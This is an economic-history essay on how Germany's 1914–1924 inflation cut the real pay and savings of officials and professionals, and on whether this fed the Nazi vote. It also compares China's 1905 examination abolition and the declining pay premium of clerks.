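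Senior and junior officials had to wait for the same pay awards, but senior officials lost far more, mainly because much of the extra pay came in flat sums. During the war employers had begun to pay cost-of-living bonuses, which they expected to withdraw when prices fell. Many gave everyone the same amount, or gave skilled employees only slightly more. For example, if two officials earned 600 and 150 marks before the war, prices rose tenfold, and each received a bonus of 1,000 marks, the senior official's 1,600 marks would buy what 160 bought before, a loss of 73%. The junior official's 1,150 marks would buy what 115 bought before, a loss of 23%.

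Family allowances had a similar effect. From 1920 the central government paid its officials a monthly sum for a wife and each child, whatever the official's grade. In October 1923 a wife and two children added 41% to a junior official's pay but only 16% to a senior official's.

The flat payments reflected a belief that the war and the peace treaty had made Germany poorer and that real pay therefore had to fall. It seemed fairest to protect what people needed to live on and let pay above that level shrink. The position of unskilled workers had also become stronger, because fewer people were moving from the countryside to compete with them. But as the gap between skilled and unskilled pay narrowed, young workers had less reason to train for a skilled trade, and in 1923 employers began to widen the gap again.

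Before the war, a middle-ranking official earned more than twice as much as a lower-ranking one, and a higher official earned nearly four times as much. Heiler found that during the inflation, the middle-ranking official earned only about one and a half times as much as the lower-ranking one, and the higher official about twice as much.

### Which employees lost most

In early 1920 the real salaries of higher officials were barely 45% of their pre-war level, according to the International Labour Office, while the lowest grades of officials still earned about as much in real terms as before the war. Skilled bank employees earned about 50% of their pre-war level, and skilled manual workers between 55 and 70%. In 1919 Prussia's Social Democratic interior minister could not find trade union secretaries willing to run rural districts for the pay. University professors that year still earned 4,200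 to 6,600 marks, with hardly any bonus, although food cost more than two and a half times as much as before the war.

The International Labour Office found that bank salaries then recovered somewhat until the end of 1923, while officials' salaries kept falling. Heiler's yearly averages for higher officials, however, stay between 34 and 38% of the pre-war level from 1920 to 1923. His series starts in April 1920, and living costs had risen by 23% in the two months before that, so he may have missed part of the decline. His figure for 1923 is also too high, as he acknowledged, because money lost value between when a salary was calculated and when officials could spend it.

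Manual workers' real pay had begun to fall during the war. By 1917, the real weekly wage of typesetters had fallen to 49% of its 1913 level and that of miners to 63%, according to official figures reproduced in Bry's *Wages during War, Inflation, and Dictatorship* (1960). Arms factories were bidding for workers and could pass the cost on to the government, but printing firms could not pass on their costs in this way. The table compares several groups over the three postwar years with the most reliable figures.

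| Group | Average real pay in 1920–22 as a percentage of the pre-war level | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Higher officials | 36 | Heiler |
| Industrial chemists in their tenth year | 40 | Heiler |
| Middle-ranking officials | 45 | Heiler |
| Bank employees doing more difficult work | 55 | Heiler |
| Typesetters | 64 | Bry |
| Skilled railway workers | 68 | Bry |
| Lower officials | 72 | Heiler |
| Miners | 79 | Bry |
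| Junior bank assistants | 86 | Heiler |
| Unskilled railway workers | 92 | Bry |

The best-paid and most highly trained people lost the most, and junior bank assistants did better than miners. Prewar pay predicts the losses better than the kind of work does, as one would expect if flat bonuses were the main cause.

The figures for officials apply to a married man with two children. An unmarried lower official earned about a quarter less, so his real salary may have been only about half its pre-war level. The pre-war salaries of chemists and bank staff are estimates.

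Real pay was probably lower than either study suggests. The cost-of-living index followed the budget of a working-class family living on a poor post-war diet, so it understated how much more a professional household had to spend to live as it had before. Heiler thought the index also gave too much weight to rent, which the government kept very low, and that real incomes were therefore 5 to 10% below his figures. The International Labour Office warned that officials and bank employees did not represent all professional workers.

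Salaries recovered quickly once the currency was stable. By June 1924 most officials were within 10% of their pre-war pay, according to the International Labour Office, though higher officials were further behind. Heiler estimated that in July higher officials received 77% of their pre-war pay, middle-ranking officials 81% and lower officials 88%. Skilled manual workers' pay was about 10% below its pre-war level in September.

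This recovery fits the earlier bargaining example, since inflation had not made these employees easier to replace. A typesetter or copyist replaced by a machine could not have expected a similar recovery. Not every official benefited, however, as the government planned to cut 114,000 posts, about 13% of its officials, between December 1923 and March 1924. Those it dismissed had to live on reduced incomes until they found other work.

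### Doctors, lawyers and writers

Self-employed professionals usually could not raise their fees freely, because the law or a large customer set them. They were also paid late.

More than half of German adults belonged to a health insurance fund, and the funds agreed fees with the doctors' associations. Munich's largest fund paid its doctors about two months after the end of each quarter. The fee for a consultation was worth 83 pre-war pfennigs in 1918. In 1922 it was worth 42 in the quarter when the doctor saw the patient, but only 15 by the time the fund paid. On 29 December 1923 the fund settled the balance it owed for July to September. The payment for all its doctors together was 1.51 trillion paper marks, which were then worth 1.51 gold marks. Private practice shrank as well, because many middle-class families could no longer afford a doctor.

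Lawyers' fees depended on the sum in dispute, under a scale fixed by law. The government raised the scale repeatedly but always too late. In 1922, the fee for a medium-sized case that took nine months was worth about 6% of what it had been before the war. The number of civil suits also fell, from about 2.6 million a year in 1911–15 to 1.35 million in 1920, partly because it was no longer worth suing to collect an old debt. Heiler estimated that the average lawyer earned little more than a third of the pre-war income. In 1923 some lawyers applied for jobs as court clerks.

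Among lawyers, those allowed to appear only in the lower courts did worst, because these courts could hear only cases below a limit set in marks. By August 1923 the limit was worth less than 7 pre-war marks, so even a dispute over half a pig usually had to go before three judges in a higher court.

Senior newspaper editors in Bavaria earned about three-quarters as much as a higher official in 1920–22. They increasingly had to write articles that their papers had once bought from freelancers. Heiler thought that freelance writers' incomes moved much as editors' salaries did, though he had no direct figures. Few authors depended on writing alone. In a 1921 survey, only about a third of respondents made it their main occupation, and almost all of these wrote literature. Scholars mostly lived on a salary from a university or another profession, so they lost income from both their salaries and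 their writing.

Painters and sculptors had a brief boom because people with war profits or untaxed income bought art to get rid of their money. One survey found that artists were two to three times as busy in 1920 as before the war. But their prices had risen only three- to fourfold, while living costs had risen tenfold. Another survey, by an official of the artists' associations, found that twice as many artists in Düsseldorf and Munich needed charity in 1921 as in 1914. Both surveys may be right, since a boom can make well-known painters rich without helping the rest. By 1924 hardly anyone was buying single works.

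### The savings that paid for education and independence

Unlike salaries, most savings could not recover in 1924. Heiler estimated that Germans had held well over 60 billion marks in bonds, savings accounts and other fixed-interest investments, and lost nearly all of it. A family with 20,000 marks in 4% bonds had received 800 marks a year in interest, about five months' pay for a lower official before the war. In December 1922, 800 marks bought little more than one mark had bought in 1913. In August 1924, old mortgage bonds still traded at only 3 to 5% of their face value. Savings banks expected to repay at most 3% of pre-war deposits.

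Many educated families relied on such income. In the 1870s the statistician Ernst Engel calculated the cost of raising and training a higher official and his wife and keeping them at the standard their position required. His total was 4,814 marks a year, while the average salary was 4,082. Parents or the wife's family often had to make up the difference. By Engel's figures, a couple could barely give two children, a boy and a girl, the education they had received themselves.

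Parents seem to have cut other spending before they cut education. At Bavarian universities, the share of students whose fathers worked in public service or the churches stayed at about a third between 1913–14 and 1921–22, while total student numbers rose from 9,430 to 13,437. The share whose fathers lived on investments fell from 6.0% to 3.2%. These figures predate the worst of the inflation, and students may have had to live in great poverty to stay enrolled.

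Savings had also been a source of bargaining power. A doctor or writer with a private income could refuse a bad contract and wait for a better one. Without that income, refusing meant earning nothing. This may help explain why more artists and writers took paid employment, or agreed to supply a business with a fixed number of designs by a set date. The writer Schultze, whom Heiler quotes, thought in 1923 that independent intellectual workers had fared worst, because the state still looked after its officials, however late and sparingly.

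Other groups lost savings too. In 1913, 68% of savings accounts held no more than 600 marks. Heiler believed that salaried and professional people lost most because they had rarely owned land or a business, but he had no statistics on wealth by occupation.

### Borrowers, businesses and the state

The inflation transferred wealth from savers to borrowers. A firm that had borrowed a million marks at 5% before the war owed 50,000 a year in interest. In December 1922 that payment had the buying power of about 73 pre-war marks, and the firm could repay the whole loan for the equivalent of 1,460. The economist Markus Brunnermeier and his co-authors found that interest costs fell further and employment rose more at German firms that had more debt when the inflation began.

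Businesses also gained because pay rose more slowly than their other costs. In April 1922 an hour of unskilled labour cost 40 times as much as before the war, and industrial raw materials cost 69 times as much. Exporters could therefore undercut foreign rivals. Workers shared in the benefit because more of them had jobs. Only 1.5% of trade union members were unemployed in 1922, a smaller share than before the war.

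Some of the profit disappeared later. Firms had put their money into new buildings and machines to protect it from inflation, and after prices settled in 1924 much of this equipment stood idle. Bankruptcies multiplied when the Reichsbank restricted credit that May.

Owning shares in a company was less profitable than controlling one. Measured in dollars, German share prices in 1922 averaged 9% of their 1913 level. This exaggerates the loss, since the mark lost more of its value abroad than at home, but ordinary shareholders still did badly. Companies issued large numbers of new shares cheaply and offered existing shareholders only a quarter to a half of them, so those shareholders' stakes shrank.

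Farmers, craftsmen and shopkeepers kept most of their real income because they could sell their goods at current prices, and many paid off their debts with devalued money. Landlords also owned real assets, but rent controls kept them from raising rents in line with prices. A Munich flat that had rented for 100 marks a month before the war brought in the equivalent of 4.10 prewar marks in 1922. Tenants, including many poorly paid officials, lived almost rent-free. The figures for real pay already include this gain.

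The state was among the largest borrowers. Germans had lent it more than 90 billion marks in war loans, about a third of that amount in subscriptions of 10,000 marks or less. By August 1924 these loans were worth 1% of their face value. An official who had bought war loans therefore lost money both as the state's employee and as its creditor.

Organised manual workers gained ground on educated employees for a time, though they seldom earned more than they had before the war. By 1921 collective agreements covered more than fourteen million people, up from one and a half million before the war. That year unskilled workers in some industries earned 10 to 15% more in real terms than they had before 1914, while skilled workers still earned less. These gains disappeared in the autumn of 1923. By November nearly a quarter of trade union members had no work, and almost half were on short time. The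 International Labour Office estimated that the industrial working class as a whole then had only 36 to 47% of its pre-war income. For a few months, manual workers as a group may therefore have been as far below their pre-war income as higher officials had been for years.

### Why intellectual workers bargained weakly

Officials had few alternatives to the terms the government offered. They had no right to strike, and their training was hard to use outside public service. A law of December 1920 also required state and local governments to get the central government's permission before paying their officials more than it paid for similar posts. This meant an official could no longer improve his position by threatening to leave for a city job.

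The government could have afforded to pay higher officials more. In 1922 and 1923 they received less than 4% of its salary spending, while lower officials received about three-fifths. Heiler calculated that spending 1.5 to 2% more on salaries would have let higher officials keep half of their pre-war income. Bringing all officials up to 70% of their pre-war income would have required 20 to 25% more. Lack of money may explain why officials as a whole were poor, but not why the highest grades lost so much more than the rest. Heiler thought that salaries depended partly on political power, with lower officials doing better when parties close to them governed. When the government gave higher officials a larger rise in June 1924, nearly every party attacked it as unsocial. The transport minister replied that dividing the extra money among the lower and middle grades in his department would have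 given each official less than two marks a month.

Professional people tried to organise help for themselves in 1923. Lawyers held an emergency congress in Weimar in February. In the spring, a group in Munich set out to found a relief movement for the whole impoverished middle class. The craftsmen were surprised to find doctors and artists among the members, and the movement broke up because the occupations wanted such different things. One part survived as the *Notbund geistiger Arbeiter*, or Emergency League of Intellectual Workers. In September, delegates from thirteen countries met in Bern to prepare an international league of the middle classes, and nearly failed for the same reason as the Munich group. They gave up on agreeing who belonged to the middle class and let each country decide.

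Salaried and professional people bought most of what they needed, so they wanted low prices and harsh penalties for profiteers. This conflicted with the interests of craftsmen and shopkeepers, who wanted to charge whatever it would cost to replace their stock. Professional associations also attacked rival organisations in their own occupation. Heiler searched their newspapers for evidence and found plenty of complaints and accusations but few usable facts.

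Professionals also had little bargaining power. Most of their unions could not afford even the small payments that manual workers' unions made to unemployed members during part of the slump. The number of doctors had grown from one for every 2,400 inhabitants in 1909 to one for every 1,700 in 1921, so insurance funds could replace a doctor more easily. Customers could put off buying a painting or going to court for far longer than a factory could do without coal.

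Some educated workers bargained successfully. In March 1920 the banks imposed a pay settlement after talks failed, and bank staff in several parts of Germany went on strike. A national agreement followed in October, and the real pay of those doing more difficult work rose by 29% between 1920 and 1921. Industrial chemists also had a national agreement, and the real pay of those in their tenth year rose by more than half between 1920 and 1922. Heiler gave their organisation some of the credit for this rise. But bank staff were also in great demand. There had been about 55,000 before the war, and by 1921 their unions alone had about 110,000 members. Organisation probably helped them most because employers needed more people at the same time.

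Doctors could do more damage by stopping work than most professionals. In October 1923 the government limited how many doctors could work for the insurance funds and allowed the funds to give patients cash instead of treatment if doctors refused the funds' terms. Doctors across most of the country stopped working under their contracts. The government softened the rules in November, and the doctors agreed to return in January 1924. By then, stable money had removed their main grievance, late payment, so it is hard to say how much the strike achieved.

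Officials and professionals could still vote, but the conflicts that had broken up the Munich movement also kept them from forming a strong party of their own. None of the middle-class parties founded since 1904, including several formed for the 1924 national elections, had notable success.

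## Whether impoverished educated workers turned against the state

Many people believe that the German inflation helped bring Hitler to power. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Hyperinflation Heralded the Fall of German Democracy* makes this connection, and the economist Daron Acemoglu has said that the hyperinflation "set the stage" for the Nazis' rise. The economist Paul Krugman instead blames the falling prices and depression of the early 1930s. The historian Gerald Feldman thought any connection was complicated and indirect. The economic historian Gregori Galofré-Vilà, who quotes all three, knew of no study that had tested the idea with figures, so he conducted one.

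The belief that impoverished educated workers turned against the state is most plausible as a sequence of events in Germany. Inflation destroyed the savings of educated families and halved the real pay of many officials. When the government stabilised the currency, it dismissed officials and refused to restore most of what savers had lost. Both liberal parties, the German Democratic Party and the German People's Party, had ministers in the governments that did this, so the people harmed left them for the nationalists and then for small protest parties. By the time of the depression, these voters had no loyalty left to any party that supported the republic, and they voted Nazi.

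### Savers, officials and the liberal parties

In November 1923 Germany's highest civil court ruled that borrowers could not pay off old mortgages in worthless paper marks. The government responded with an emergency decree that limited how much creditors could recover. *Inflation, Revaluation, and the Crisis of Middle-Class Politics* (Jones, 1979) describes the protest that followed. In the winter of 1925–26, civil servants made up 20% of the members of five southern branches of the Savers' Association, people in the liberal professions 10% and salaried employees 8.5%. Pensioners were the largest group, at 29%, and manual workers made up less than 3%. No similar figures exist for the rest of the country.

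Jones reports research by Thomas Childers suggesting that the liberal parties' losses in the two 1924 elections were heaviest among pensioners, small investors, widows and others on fixed incomes. Most of these voters went to the German National People's Party, a conservative nationalist party that promised to restore more of their savings. Fewer went to the National Socialist German Freedom Movement, for which Hitler's followers stood that year.

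The nationalists then joined the government and in 1925 accepted a compromise law that set a fixed percentage for each kind of debt instead of weighing each creditor's claim on its merits. Angry savers founded their own party, the People's Right Party, in 1926. It won 480,000 votes in the 1928 election, less than 2%. A confidential nationalist source estimated that 450,000 of these came from people who had voted nationalist in 1924, and that another 300,000 former nationalist voters had gone straight to the Social Democrats, the main party of organised labour, over the same issue. Nobody can check these figures, but if they are roughly right, two-fifths of the voters the nationalists lost over savings went to the Social Democrats, which does not fit a steady shift to the right.

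The older middle-class parties could not satisfy savers because they also represented borrowers. Businessmen in the German Democratic Party, for instance, were unenthusiastic about its calls for more generous repayment. Jones argues that such conflicts were breaking up the middle-class parties well before the depression, making it much easier for the Nazis to win over their voters. If so, the inflation helped the Nazis by weakening their rivals, whether or not it also drew voters to them directly.

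There is less evidence about the officials who lost their posts. The historian Harold James, in *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe*, notes that ending an inflation brought recession and unemployment and was politically damaging. Officials had understood their posts as jobs for life, so dismissal may well have turned them against the republic. But their votes could not have mattered much. Even if everyone in the 114,000 posts that the central government planned to cut had later voted Nazi, along with their spouses, they would have supplied less than 2% of the party's 13.7 million votes in July 1932. State and local governments dismissed people too, but any large effect must have come from the many officials who kept their posts and felt less secure in them.

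### Prices in 500 cities

The Nazi vote rose long after the inflation ended. The party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, 18.3% in 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. Rauchway (2023), in *Price levels and the Nazi vote*, points out that prices were falling as its vote grew. The delay suggests that inflation alone was not enough to cause the rise, but people who lost their savings in 1923 might still have reacted more strongly to a second crisis.

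*The Costs of Hyperinflation* (Galofré-Vilà, 2021) tested for such a lasting effect by comparing the official cost-of-living index for more than 500 cities with their results in all seven national elections from 1924 to 1933. Cities where prices had risen more did not give the Nazis a larger share of the vote in any of the seven. They did give more votes to the People's Right Party, and their support for the Social Democrats also differed from that of other cities.

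The index seems to measure real hardship. *Scarring through the 1923 German hyperinflation* (Galofré Vilà, 2024) compared it month by month with deaths in 280 cities and found that mortality rose with prices. The largest increases were in deaths from diseases such as influenza, tuberculosis and whooping cough, which spread more easily or kill more often when living conditions are poor.

However, a comparison between cities leaves out effects that were the same in all of them, and much of what educated workers lost was lost everywhere. Once prices had risen a trillionfold, a savings account of 20,000 marks was worth a fifty-millionth of a pre-war mark. In a city where prices had risen 20% more, it was worth a sixty-millionth, so savers in both cities had lost practically everything. The central government also set its officials' basic pay for the whole country. If the inflation had turned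 a fifth of savers and officials in every city into future Nazi voters, the Nazi vote would have been higher everywhere, but no higher where prices had risen most, and Galofré-Vilà's comparison would show no effect.

His result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that local hardship in 1923 produced Nazi voters, but weaker evidence about any particular occupation. It still has some value, because the same price differences do predict votes for the savers' own party. People who feared another inflation also had a reason to vote against the Nazis, since Social Democrats and Communists warned from the autumn of 1931 that a Nazi government would bring one. A better test for educated workers would be whether the Nazis gained more in cities that had more officials, or more savings per inhabitant, before the inflation began.

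Inflation might also have helped the Nazis by spreading hatred of Jews. Galofré-Vilà found that anti-Semitism increased more where prices rose more. In a passage Rauchway quotes, James suggests that people who rushed to get rid of their money felt they were behaving greedily, associated such behaviour with Jews, and blamed Jews for it. Rauchway replies that only people who were already anti-Semitic would reason like this, and that falling prices should then have made them less so. His first reply seems right, but the second is less convincing, since people who lose their jobs while prices fall have other reasons to look for someone to blame.

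### Spending cuts and bank failures

Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) examines whether this helped the Nazis, using results from about 1,000 districts and 100 cities in the four elections between 1930 and 1933. The Nazis won a larger share of the vote in places with deeper cuts and larger tax increases. Their share rose by a quarter to a half of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of additional austerity, which an early version of the study put at 2 to 5 percentage points.

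Places with deep cuts may also have suffered more from the depression, which could explain the result. But the link remained when the researchers compared neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, where economic conditions were similar but state governments had made different decisions. Where governments had cut health spending more, mortality was higher and the Nazis also gained more.

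Brüning's decrees repeatedly cut officials' salaries as well. Because these cuts applied nationwide, comparing districts provides little evidence of how they affected officials' votes, just as comparing local prices provides little evidence of officials' losses in 1923. The study provides clearer evidence that people punished the government for cutting services they used and raising taxes.

The inflation may also have helped Hitler indirectly. Brüning refused any measure that might raise prices because he and other Germans remembered 1923, and Galofré-Vilà thinks this led him into the austerity that helped the Nazis. But German governments could no longer borrow abroad after 1930, and Brüning also hoped that Germans' visible suffering would persuade other countries to end reparations. He might have made many of the same cuts without any memory of inflation.

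Another shock of the depression came in July 1931, when Danatbank, one of Germany's four great banks, collapsed after a large textile firm could not repay its loans. Dresdner Bank failed soon afterwards. In *From Finance to Fascism*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2020) used records of 5,610 companies and their banks to measure how much each of 205 towns and cities had depended on the two banks. Incomes fell by about 14% in the average city, and by a further 6 to 8 percentage points in cities that relied on Danatbank. The Nazi vote share also rose by up to 2.5 points more in those cities between September 1930 and July 1932, a period when it rose by 19 points nationally.

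Dresdner Bank's failure reduced local incomes about as much as Danatbank's but won the Nazis no additional votes. Doerr and colleagues attribute the difference to Danatbank's well-known Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt. Dresdner had no prominent Jewish leaders, so the Nazis could blame Jewish bankers for Danatbank's failure but not for Dresdner's. Danatbank's failure also won the Nazis more votes in cities with a long history of anti-Semitism, measured by medieval persecutions and by votes for anti-Jewish parties before 1914. These results suggest that a fall in income is not enough to cause extremism. People also needed a political explanation for their loss, which the Nazis could offer more easily in some cities than in others. The researchers looked for evidence that memories of the hyperinflation explained their results and found none.

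### How officials and employees voted

None of these comparisons shows which people in a city voted Nazi. The ballot was secret, so occupations from the census can be compared with votes only as totals. In July 1932 white-collar workers made up 14.4% of the workforce, and 31.1% of eligible voters chose the Nazis. Those totals would be possible if every white-collar worker had voted Nazi or if none had.

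King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) narrowed the range in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, using figures for 681 districts. For every group in each district, they calculated limits on how many people could have voted Nazi. In a district with 247 domestic employees, for example, no more than 247 of them could have done so. They then used the differences between districts to estimate the most likely figure within those limits. They did this separately for six kinds of district, distinguished by religion and unemployment. Their results for mainly Protestant districts, where the Nazis were strongest, are below.

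| Group | Share of the national workforce | Nazi vote in Protestant districts, July 1932, compared with the national share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, such as shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers and lawyers | 16.4% | Far higher |
| Domestic employees and relatives helping in a family business | 19.7% | Higher |
| Manual workers with jobs | 31.4% | No higher |
| White-collar workers with jobs | 14.4% | No higher |
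| Unemployed | 18.1% | Lower |

King and colleagues argue that the self-employed and the unemployed both suffered badly in the depression but wanted different things. The unemployed wanted state support and turned mainly to the Communists. The self-employed were unlikely to lose their work altogether, had property to protect, and preferred a party that promised to help small business.

White-collar workers supported the Nazis at about the national rate, but in July 1932 that rate was 31% of eligible voters, so it is not evidence of loyalty to the republic. The average could also hide a difference between officials, who made up about 31% of the category, and private salaried employees, who made up about 69%. If 40% of officials and 27% of employees had voted Nazi, for example, the combined figure would still be 31%. Childers and the political scientist Jürgen Falter studied the two groups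 separately and found officials somewhat more inclined towards the Nazis than salaried employees. Officials had depended on the state for their security, so Brüning's pay cuts may explain this as well as the losses of 1923.

Falter called the Nazis a people's party of protest because they drew votes from every class, with the middle class as their core. King and colleagues reply that a fast-growing party almost always gains in most social groups, so this broad support does not explain what was unusual about the Nazis' voters.

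Doctors, lawyers and writers who worked for themselves belong to the most strongly Nazi group in the table. But shopkeepers, craftsmen and farmers far outnumbered them, so the group's vote is weak evidence of how these professionals voted. The estimates for this group also need caution, because King and colleagues had to estimate thirty numbers for each district from eleven totals. In Protestant districts with high unemployment, nearly all the self-employed appear to have voted Nazi in July 1932, which is hard to believe of such a varied group. In Catholic districts with high unemployment, they appear to have strongly favoured the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party, a result King and colleagues cannot explain.

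They also estimated how people changed parties between 1930 and July 1932. In Protestant districts, only 13 to 26% of those who had voted liberal in 1930 moved to the Nazis, and at least as many stopped voting or chose a small party. The Nazis gained much more from people who had not voted in 1930 or had supported small parties, about half of whom voted Nazi in July 1932. Savers who had left the liberals in 1924 could have been among them. Ruined savings may therefore have eventually led some people to vote Nazi, but the figures cannot show how many.

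### China after the examinations

Before China abolished its civil service examinations in 1905, a young man who passed the lowest of the three levels was exempt from taxes and corporal punishment, and could earn a living by teaching, assisting officials or managing local affairs. Passing the higher levels could lead to government office. Bai and Jia report that at least two million men registered for each round of the lowest examination, which had about 30,000 places. If all candidates had equal chances, one who tried ten times over about fifteen years had a 14% chance of passing. Preparation was expensive, but perhaps a third of households owned enough land to support one candidate, and clans often helped promising boys from poor families.

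In January 1904 the court approved a plan to phase out the examinations over about ten years. Then Japan defeated Russia, and reformers attributed the victory to modern schools. On 2 September 1905 the government ended the examinations at every level. Holders of higher degrees received a few alternatives, but candidates who had studied the Confucian classics for years and not yet passed got nothing. The new system favoured people who had studied abroad, and few families other than those of officials and the rich could afford to send their sons.

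Bai and Jia's test depends on how the government had allocated places. Each of 262 prefectures, the districts below a province, had a quota that had not changed since 1873. The government had mostly set it by giving each county one of a few standard numbers of places, such as 8, 12, 15 or 20, and adding some for the prefecture as a whole. Quotas therefore matched population poorly. With 100 places, a prefecture of half a million people had 200 per million, while one of two million had only 50, so the abolition took away more opportunities per person in the smaller prefecture.

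They then counted the members of six revolutionary organisations who came from each prefecture between 1900 and 1906, and compared how participation changed after September 1905 in prefectures with high and low quotas. The probability that anyone from a prefecture joined rose by 7.7 percentage points more in prefectures with about twice as many places per person. The average probability was about 16%. Before the abolition, participation had followed similar trends in both groups. Prefectures with higher quotas also had more uprisings in the revolution of 1911. The same difference in quotas raised the probability of an early uprising by about 5 percentage points, a third of the average.

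### Objections to the Chinese evidence

Prefectures with high quotas were richer and more important, and might have become more rebellious for other reasons. Bai and Jia controlled for population, trade, cities and several other differences. They also looked at the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, an uprising against foreigners and Christians. Quotas did not predict where it occurred, so high-quota prefectures were evidently not more violent in general.

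Bai and Jia then looked for differences in quotas that had nothing to do with local politics. Prefectures with many small rivers tended to contain more counties, and each county usually added some examination places to the prefecture's quota. Comparing prefectures by the quotas predicted from their rivers gave the same main result. This comparison is valid only if small rivers did not encourage revolution in some other way, and they found no sign that the rivers affected transport, farming or climate enough to matter.

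The timing is a more serious problem, because Sun Yat-sen and other revolutionaries founded the Chinese Revolutionary Alliance, the largest of the six organisations, in Tokyo in August 1905, only weeks before the abolition. It would have recruited new members even without the abolition, especially among Chinese students in Japan. Bai and Jia found that places with more students in Japan produced more revolutionaries, but the difference was about the same before and after 1905, so the students cannot easily account for the change. However, the membership lists end in 1906, which leaves little more than a year to observe the effect of abolition. They also include only registered members of national organisations, so they miss most of the local followers. The figures for 1911 help because they come from a separate source, a map that a Tokyo newspaper published that November.

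The comparison is also between places, so it cannot show that the new revolutionaries were disappointed candidates. Bai and Jia found biographies of 63 leading members of the Alliance. Of the 29 who first joined a revolutionary group before 1905, 12 had only a traditional education, compared with 20 of the 34 who joined afterwards. The share rose, as expected, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance among so few people. The median age of those who joined the Alliance was 24, about the usual age for passing the first examination.

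Contemporaries also saw a connection. Liu Dapeng, a village scholar and degree-holder in Shanxi province, worried in his diary in December 1905 that students were joining new organisations and that "disasters and calamities will arise from them". Hu Hanmin, a leading revolutionary, later asked who would have followed the revolution if the examinations had continued. Liu's diary is the better evidence because he wrote it before the revolution.

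Abolishing the examinations probably did increase revolutionary activity, as Turchin's theory of elite overproduction would predict, and the effect was large compared with the small number of revolutionaries. But it led very few of the candidates who lost their prospects to join a national organisation. The lists contain 1,277 people, fewer than one for every 1,500 men who had registered for a single round of examinations.

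### When lost prospects led to revolt

The Chinese candidates had lost their future careers, which no pay settlement could restore, whereas most German officials kept their posts and had largely recovered their salaries by mid-1924. Ordinary people in China had few ways to express discontent short of rebellion. Disappointed candidates could join existing revolutionary groups, and the dynasty they opposed had lost a series of wars. Bai and Jia found that quotas had a stronger effect where people had closer social ties, which make it easier to organise. Germans could vote, sue their debtors and found parties, so their loss of income in the 1920s led mostly to lawsuits, petitions and votes for other parties.

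The people who had lost most did not gain power in either China or Germany. Educated people could help to bring down a government, but controlling its successor required an army or a mass party. In China, the revolution of 1911 began with a mutiny of soldiers at Wuchang, and the last emperor abdicated in February 1912. Yuan Shikai, who commanded the strongest army, became president, and after he died in 1916 regional commanders fought for control of the country. In Germany, the Nazi leadership took power and ended free elections. In April 1933 it passed a law to dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents from the civil service.

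Historians could learn much more from individual records than from these comparisons of places. In China, they could match the names of revolutionaries with local examination registers to see whether men who had repeatedly failed joined the revolutionaries more often after 1905 than men of the same age and district who had passed or never competed. In Germany, they could match personnel files with Nazi membership cards and compare officials who lost their posts in 1923–24 with colleagues of the same grade who kept them. If the dismissed officials joined no more often, dismissal probably did little to make them Nazis. Historians could also use records of savings claims to compare officials who had lost a fortune with those who had little to lose. Party members were a small and unusually committed part of the Nazis' support, though, and nobody can recover how an individual voted.

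## How office work lost its pay advantage

In the middle of the nineteenth century, a British clerk usually worked in a small office close to his employer. The sociologist David Lockwood described such offices in *The Blackcoated Worker* (1958). A clerk wrote the letters and kept the accounts, and over the years he learned about the firm's customers, debts and secrets. This knowledge made him hard to replace, but it was worth much less to any other firm. His employer had to trust him with money, so a personal recommendation mattered a great deal. Some young men accepted poor pay because they hoped to become partners, but few did.

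The skills were also scarce. In 1850 the United States Army paid the civilian clerks at its forts in Baltimore, Philadelphia and New York $2.35 a day, while production workers in the region's factories earned about $1.10. Goldin (1998), in *Egalitarianism and the Returns to Education*, notes that these clerks were bookkeepers and business managers, so an ordinary copying clerk probably earned less.

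### Why employers could replace clerks more easily

Barely a tenth of young Americans finished high school in 1910, but about half did by the mid-1930s. Older high schools had prepared pupils for college with Latin and rhetoric, while the new ones taught typing, shorthand and accounting. An employer could therefore hire a stranger with a diploma instead of training a boy for years.

Girls finished high school at higher rates than boys in almost every state, and many of them went into offices. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that about 20% of working women outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50% did by 1950. Some employers would not hire married women or keep women who married. Turnover was high and experience brought little extra pay. A firm that expects its typists to leave within a few years has good reason to organise the work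 so that a newcomer can take over.

Machines also made clerks more alike. The economist David Deming explains in Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work* that a shorthand writer could take down 100 words a minute, about three times the speed of ordinary handwriting, but shorthand took months to learn and most people could not read it. A good typist could work as fast and produce a page anyone could read, with carbon copies. Adding machines did sums that some bookkeepers had done in their heads. Large companies set up pools of typists and sent one to whichever manager needed her. Braverman thought similar divisions of work weakened clerks.

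Employers nevertheless wanted more clerks than ever. Clerical workers made up less than 5% of American employees outside farming in 1900, 8% in 1910 and 11% in 1920. Typists and secretaries alone grew from under 0.5% of all workers in 1900 to 3% in 1950. Deming attributes this growth to the typewriter, which made written records cheap but still needed someone to operate it. Businesses could afford to keep records of meetings, sales and customers that they had never kept before.

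### The fall in clerks' pay

The United States census did not collect data on earnings until 1940. *The Decline of Non-Competing Groups* (Goldin and Katz, 1995) compares the pay of ordinary office workers, mainly clerks, typists, secretaries and bookkeepers, with that of factory production workers over the preceding fifty years. It uses ten sources, including censuses of manufactures and state surveys. The table gives office pay as a multiple of the pay of production workers of the same sex.

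| Group | 1890–95 | Mid- to late 1920s | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in ordinary office jobs | 1.7 | 1.1 | about 1.1 |
| Men in office jobs, including managers | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.66 |
| Women in ordinary office jobs | 1.9 | about 1.5 | about 1.5 |
| Male typists and stenographers | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.1 |
| Female typists and stenographers | 2.1 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

The pay premium for ordinary office jobs over factory work fell from about 70% to 10% for men and from about 90% to 50% for women. Clerks did not necessarily become poorer, because the premium also shrinks when factory pay rises faster than office pay. German officials in 1920, by contrast, lost buying power along with their pay advantage.

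Most of the fall in the premium for office work came during the First World War, when employers were short of unskilled workers and raised their pay. Labourers in manufacturing earned 50% of what more skilled workers earned in 1914, 58% in 1919 and 51% in 1926. The premium for office work did not recover, so the war cannot be the whole explanation.

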